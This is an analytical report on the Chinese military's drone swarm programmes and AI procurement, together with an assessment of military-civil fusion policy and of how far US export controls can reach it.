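Requests for bids are a step closer to equipment than articles, because a PLA office has to decide that it wants something and is willing to pay for it. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

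Many requests concerned the central problem of the 2013 study. The PLA wanted software that could combine data from several kinds of sensor and track surface ships, and many requests were about finding submarines. It also asked about drone-mounted lasers that could mark a target for a guided missile. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few covered damage assessment.

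One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). This suggests at least one PLA office was still looking for this ability when state media were already advertising larger swarms. The office may have wanted greater range or reliability than the demonstrations offered.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of prototyping and rapid experiment, and they found no request for a major weapon system. A published request does not prove that anyone delivered a working product. They largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover separately, so the study covers the software behind a strike better than it covers swarms. It also excludes classified purchases. The requests are no longer online, and the study doesn't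 cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the examples.

Figures for spending on the drones themselves are weaker. CNA cites a Chinese financial report that put military demand at about 6 billion yuan (840 million dollars) in 2023 and expected it to pass 10 billion yuan a year by the end of the 2021-2025 plan, an increase of about 67 per cent. But the estimate assumes that China spends about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does, so it shows what investors were being told and can't serve as a record of purchases.

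### What it has shown, exercised and put at its bases

In 2020 the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state company, tested a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones. It also released drones from a helicopter. In May 2021 state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones. Wang Mingliang, an air force colonel and professor, told viewers that the test was an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that China did not yet have one.

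China has continued to display swarm systems, showing Swarm I at the 2021 Zhuhai air show and Swarm II in 2024. Swarm II has a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and an endurance of more than an hour, according to 3DTested. State television has since said that one person can control more than 200 such drones, launched from several vehicles, and that the drones can keep cooperating after losing contact with the operator. If they can cooperate without the operator, they would meet the definition of a swarm and answer the worry about jamming, but an independent observer would need to see them do it while being jammed.

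Even if the published speed is accurate, it limits what Swarm II can do. The drones would need about 80 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. They could matter a great deal on a beach if a ship or aircraft carried them near it. But they would have to fly for ten hours to reach even a stationary carrier 1,000 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and they would gain only about 45 kilometres an hour on a carrier moving away at 30 knots.

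The best public evidence of a swarm in an exercise is from July 2021, when an amphibious brigade of the PLA's 73rd Group Army practised seizing an island. State television described the drones as the "vanguard of attack" in the first such use. Small rotor-driven drones scouted the defences before the troops went in. According to a later article in *Weapon*, some also jammed the enemy and others made suicide attacks. State television did not say how many drones took part. The brigade did not use the fixed-wing drones from the launcher tests, so the exercise does not show that that system had entered service.

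Crewed and unmanned aircraft have also exercised together. The TB-001, a large armed drone, joined crewed forces in the 2024 Joint Sword exercise around Taiwan, according to T2COM (2025), the US Army command that produced the Red Diamond article on Chinese drones. This suggests some coordination, but does not show that a pilot directed a drone. T2COM also defines a swarm as two or more drones "working in unison", which is broad enough to include many ordinary formations.

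Converted fighters are the clearest case of a plan that became a deployed force. Easton and Hsiao had listed unmanned conversions of the J-6, a jet that the Chinese air force first flew in the 1960s. Using satellite images from February 2026, the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies identified what appear to be such aircraft at six bases near the Taiwan Strait, five in Fujian province and one in Guangdong. Marine Link's *China stations jets-turned-drones at bases near Taiwan Strait, report says* (2026) describes lines of them parked on the airfields. They could attack targets or draw fire away from better aircraft. A converted J-6 can do this without AI or contact with other drones, so the deployment strengthens the case for mass attacks but is not evidence about autonomy either way.

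The Pentagon's annual China report of December 2025 called the country's military buildup "historic", according to *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). That judgement covers the whole PLA, and overall growth does not show whether plans for swarms have become usable forces.

### The 2013 forecasts, checked

Easton and Hsiao expected the fleet to grow significantly, as FlightGlobal noted at the time. They were less confident that crewed aircraft would direct drones, saying only that air force engineers had begun to explore the idea.

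| Expectation in 2013 | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drone fleet will grow significantly | More models in regular use; converted fighters at six bases. No authoritative public total | Borne out |
| Drones will help missiles find carriers | Suitable long-range aircraft in service; PLA requests for AI to track ships. No public test of the whole sequence against a moving ship | Partly borne out |
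| Drones will attack in swarms | Converted jets available for mass attacks; launcher tests and one reported landing exercise with a small-drone swarm. No proof of self-coordination under jamming | Partly borne out |
| Crewed aircraft will direct groups of drones | Many articles; a joint exercise with both kinds of aircraft. No public proof of a pilot directing drones in a PLA unit | Not shown |

The carrier result deserves the most attention because the 2013 argument depended on it. China now has more of the necessary parts than it did then. It is still uncertain whether China can turn a drone's sighting into a missile launch, and the 2013 study gave no source for this step that outsiders could check. Jones and colleagues identify joint operations and unplanned targets as likely weaknesses, both of which bear on this step.

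### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To show that the PLA has a usable swarm force, analysts would need to identify a regular unit that owns the launchers and trains with them every year. Satellite images of the same vehicles at the same brigade would help, as would orders for spare drones, batteries and instructors. The decisive test would be an unscripted exercise in which an opponent jams the swarm's links and shoots down some of its drones. The PLA would have a true swarm if the surviving drones then reassigned the tasks among themselves.

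Carrier targeting needs a different test, in which a drone finds a ship whose course the missile crew does not know in advance and the crew hits it using the drone's reports. Foreign radars and satellites could observe much of such a test even if Beijing did not announce it. The equivalent test for teaming would have a pilot in an ordinary squadron give drones new tasks in flight, preferably after something had gone wrong with the original plan.

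Purchasing records could change opinions sooner. If the PLA moved from three-month experiments to large repeat orders and maintenance contracts, the sceptics' case would weaken, because it would be paying to keep systems that they believe its units cannot use. Requests from the same offices for the same prototypes in 2028 would instead cast doubt on the view that the force is nearly ready. Neither pattern would show how commanders behave under fire, which exercises can only approximate.

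## How far civilian technology reaches the Chinese military, and what the United States should do

Purchasing records also show who sells to the PLA. Some American officials have argued that almost any Chinese company or university could be a supplier, while other analysts think few are.

### A policy that went quiet

Military-civil fusion is older than Xi Jinping's rule. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study. Deng mainly wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the civilian economy to strengthen the military.

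Xi appears to have made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the party created a central commission to oversee it, with Xi as director, and every province set up its own. American officials then began to attack the policy in speeches. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, found no public use of the term by Xi after 2019. The term is also missing from the outlines of China's five-year plans issued in March 2021 and March 2026.

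China seems to have continued its policy of military-civil fusion while using the term less. The party charter, as revised in 2022, still included fusion among the party's strategies, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan barely mentioned fusion, but an appendix referred to a separate, unpublished provincial plan for its "deep development." In Qingdao, a laboratory founded by a civilian marine institute and the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its naval work.

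*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* concludes that a secret national plan "almost certainly" exists. That is plausible, but the only direct evidence is one appendix from one province. The surviving offices show that officials still work on fusion, but not how much they have achieved.

### Compulsion or incentives

The broadest warning came from the US government in 2020, when the State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* described a strategy, overseen personally by Xi, to remove the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. According to the document, China was also collecting foreign technology through investment, recruitment of researchers, academic partnerships and theft, and foreign laboratories and firms were helping to build the PLA's future systems, "often without their knowledge or consent". If that is right, the best argument for broad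 controls is that exporters can put little trust in a Chinese partner's promise of peaceful use and cannot know in advance which buyers are safe.

Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, and Vice President Mike Pence went further and said that Chinese law forced companies to share technology with the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had pointed to a change in China's constitution. Kania and Laskai traced it to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members and only lists fusion among other strategies. Chinese legislators had a draft fusion law by late 2018 but made little progress on it over the next two years.

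The lack of a law is only partly reassuring. Several Chinese security laws contain vague duties to help the state, and officials can pressure a company without citing any of them. Kania and Laskai accept this but doubt that pressure works well as a routine way to obtain technology. A modern weapon can have thousands of suppliers, and companies know how to stall. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it chose to supply them on paper, which made them harder to use.

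Kania and Laskai saw fusion as an attempt to fix a weakness. Inefficient state companies dominated the arms industry, and the PLA had little contact with the country's best technology firms. In 2019 Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. The licences for this work could cost a million yuan (about 141,000 dollars) and take years to obtain, and companies with foreign investors could not get them. More than 35 investment funds for fusion had announced a combined 68.5 billion dollars, but Chinese funds often announce amounts they only hope to raise.

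They therefore recommended targeting the riskiest relationships, and thought that barring all Chinese students would damage American science. But they also named drones and robotics among the few fields where fusion had already had some success. In testimony two years later, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) still called the policy consequential and thought it might matter most in new fields such as robotics and AI. The two sides therefore disagree less about drones and AI than about the Chinese economy as a whole.

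### Who won the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, extracted the details with language models and checked a sample by hand. An award is stronger evidence than a request for bids because the PLA has chosen a seller. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract.

They then studied the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts. They called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not report state ownership. In the table, the number of state-owned enterprises and their contract total are calculated from the study's other figures.

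| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Reported value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about 26 per cent of the reported money, because the state arms groups still get the larger contracts. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

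Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion hardest. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology, and McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the policy caused the change.

They also found that all three groups won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and took this as a sign of real competition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice. It leaves out, for example, a small company that bid ten times and always lost. The notices also name only the three best bids for each contract.

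The contract awards are evidence against both views. The thousands of organisations competing for small contracts look more like businesses following incentives than businesses forced to work for the military. Winners can gain access to unadvertised PLA contracts, which often have better margins than civilian work. The PLA is also no longer as cut off from newer companies as Kania and Laskai described in 2021, at least when it buys AI.

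The notices cannot show what proportion of China's AI companies work for the PLA, because they name only those that bid. They also exclude classified contracts. Some of the "nontraditional" companies almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. The awards with published values total 535.5 million dollars over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing. If only May to December of each year is counted, awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or about 20 per cent (McFaul and colleagues give 16).

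### Civilian drone companies

Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, is the most striking case in the CSET study. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, the armed drone that took part in the 2024 exercise around Taiwan. The Rocket Force has used the drone for reconnaissance near Japan and Taiwan. The PLA had historically bought its weapons systems from state companies, and McFaul and colleagues call this sale one of the first known cases of an outside firm supplying a complete system.

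But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of the state aircraft design institute in Chengdu, where he worked on fighter jets, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company. The new firm drew on state expertise to make a product for the PLA. That is a success for fusion, but it differs from the PLA adopting technology developed for civilians.

Chengdu JOUAV is closer to the usual idea of fusion. It makes commercial drones, reports customers in 40 countries and is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. It won 12 PLA contracts in the two years, most of them for drones and related equipment.

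In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, Hosford (2026) looked for military uses in products from China's civilian drone industry. The products included several that few farmers or film-makers need, such as a radar-absorbing coating that withstands very high temperatures, a data link with a range of 100 kilometres, and an AI camera module that recognises targets and fits on a small quadcopter. A small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, was promoting the module for "visual strike".

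The products show whom the companies hope to sell to, and Hosford thinks Xuzhou Shuotai is probably still looking for PLA contracts. Hosford also argues that civilian companies' claims about swarms make it more believable that one person can control 96 of China Electronics Technology Group's drones, but one company's sales claims cannot confirm another's. The group is also a state arms maker, so even a genuine swarm from its engineers would be little evidence of how far civilian technology reaches the military.

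### What export controls can stop

The main American tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. On 16 September 2025 the department added a range of Chinese technology companies that it accused of working with the PLA, according to *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon keeps another list, under a law known as Section 1260H, of companies it believes support military-civil fusion. It updated that list on 8 June 2026, according to FDD's *Military-civil fusion*.

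Technology controls are easy to justify for the three universities that built drones for decades before the 2013 study. Their military work was already public in 2013, so the case for restrictions doesn't depend on a theory of military-civil fusion. The three, Northwestern Polytechnical, Beihang and the Nanjing aeronautics university, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that work closely with the PLA. By McFaul and colleagues' count, all seven won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. Northwestern Polytechnical won the most, with 33, including one worth almost 700,000 dollars to design and verify an algorithm.

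Other universities are much harder to judge. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work helps the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two of the AI contracts, it rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not cover another eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which has no rating, won one for prototype hardware that helps a swarm navigate together.

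These cases support the State Department's view that a civilian reputation is a poor guide to whether an institution does military work. They don't justify treating every university as a military laboratory, since the contracts identify specific projects that an American partner could ask about. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could end useful research partnerships. According to CSET, their co-author Sam Bresnick told The Wall Street Journal that Washington was drawn to a "sledgehammer approach" because it was easy.

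Putting an organisation on the Entity List does not stop the PLA from buying from it. The United States added the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, part of China Electronics Technology Group, to the list in December 2022 because of its work on AI chips for the military. Over the next two years the institute won five AI contracts, one worth 5.1 million dollars. The listing may still have made its work slower or more expensive, but contract awards do not measure either effect.

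Officials who restrict companies by name also have to track changes in ownership. The AI company iFlytek was added to the list in late 2019. It reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

Controls should work best where China still depends on foreign suppliers. Lee (2025), a major writing for the US Marine Corps University, argues that reliance on foreign semiconductors is holding fusion back. But the US-China Commission judged in *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) that China was already among the world's leaders in missile and space technology and that tighter American controls were unlikely to make much difference. Hosford puts China far ahead of everyone else in batteries. The United States may therefore be able to deny the PLA chips for its drones, but probably not the drones' batteries or the missiles they guide.

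Narrow controls might also discourage Chinese companies from doing military work. Kania and Laskai thought that those with global ambitions might avoid it to keep their foreign business. If Washington treats every Chinese company as a military supplier, a company gains nothing by refusing to work for the PLA.

Supporters of broad controls can fairly reply that the PLA publishes award notices only after it has chosen a supplier, and never publishes them for classified contracts. If the United States acts on the notices, the PLA could also stop naming its suppliers, as Beijing stopped talking about fusion after American officials used the term to justify penalties. Even so, the evidence favours controls on advanced chips and on organisations with known PLA work over a presumption against all Chinese technology companies.

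### What the institute and its people contributed

Mark Stokes came closest to a study of fusion with a December 2016 report on fusion and the foreign expansion of China's arms industry. He and Greg Levesque published it through Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm, not the Project 2049 Institute. The report reached other specialists such as Kania and Laskai, who cite it in their first footnote. Levesque's *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) also drew on the firm's research, and described China's attempt to change its central planning system as a gamble. Stokes could reach Congress through his appearances before the US-China Commission, but these do not show that the commission or Congress adopted his views on fusion.

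Randall Schriver was at the Pentagon in October 2019, when Pence attacked military-civil fusion in a speech. This does not show what part, if any, Schriver had in the policy. The State Department's 2020 account refers readers to speeches and briefings by Pompeo, Pence and other officials, and mentions neither Schriver nor the institute.

The institute wrote more about what the United States and Taiwan should build. In June 2020 it published a third report on drones, following the 2013 study and the 2017 field guide. Easton, Stokes and colleagues (2020) assessed Taiwan's own drones and argued that Taiwan needed advanced unmanned systems to deter a PLA attack or help defeat one. The institute also ran a programme on defence-industrial cooperation and secure supply chains between the United States and Taiwan.

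In their 2013 study, Easton and Hsiao recommended shelters, runway repair and lasers. They did not ask Washington to restrict what Chinese drone makers could buy or learn from abroad, although their evidence could have supported an argument for such controls. They described the universities behind the drones in detail and named an American company among the participants in a Chinese unmanned helicopter project.
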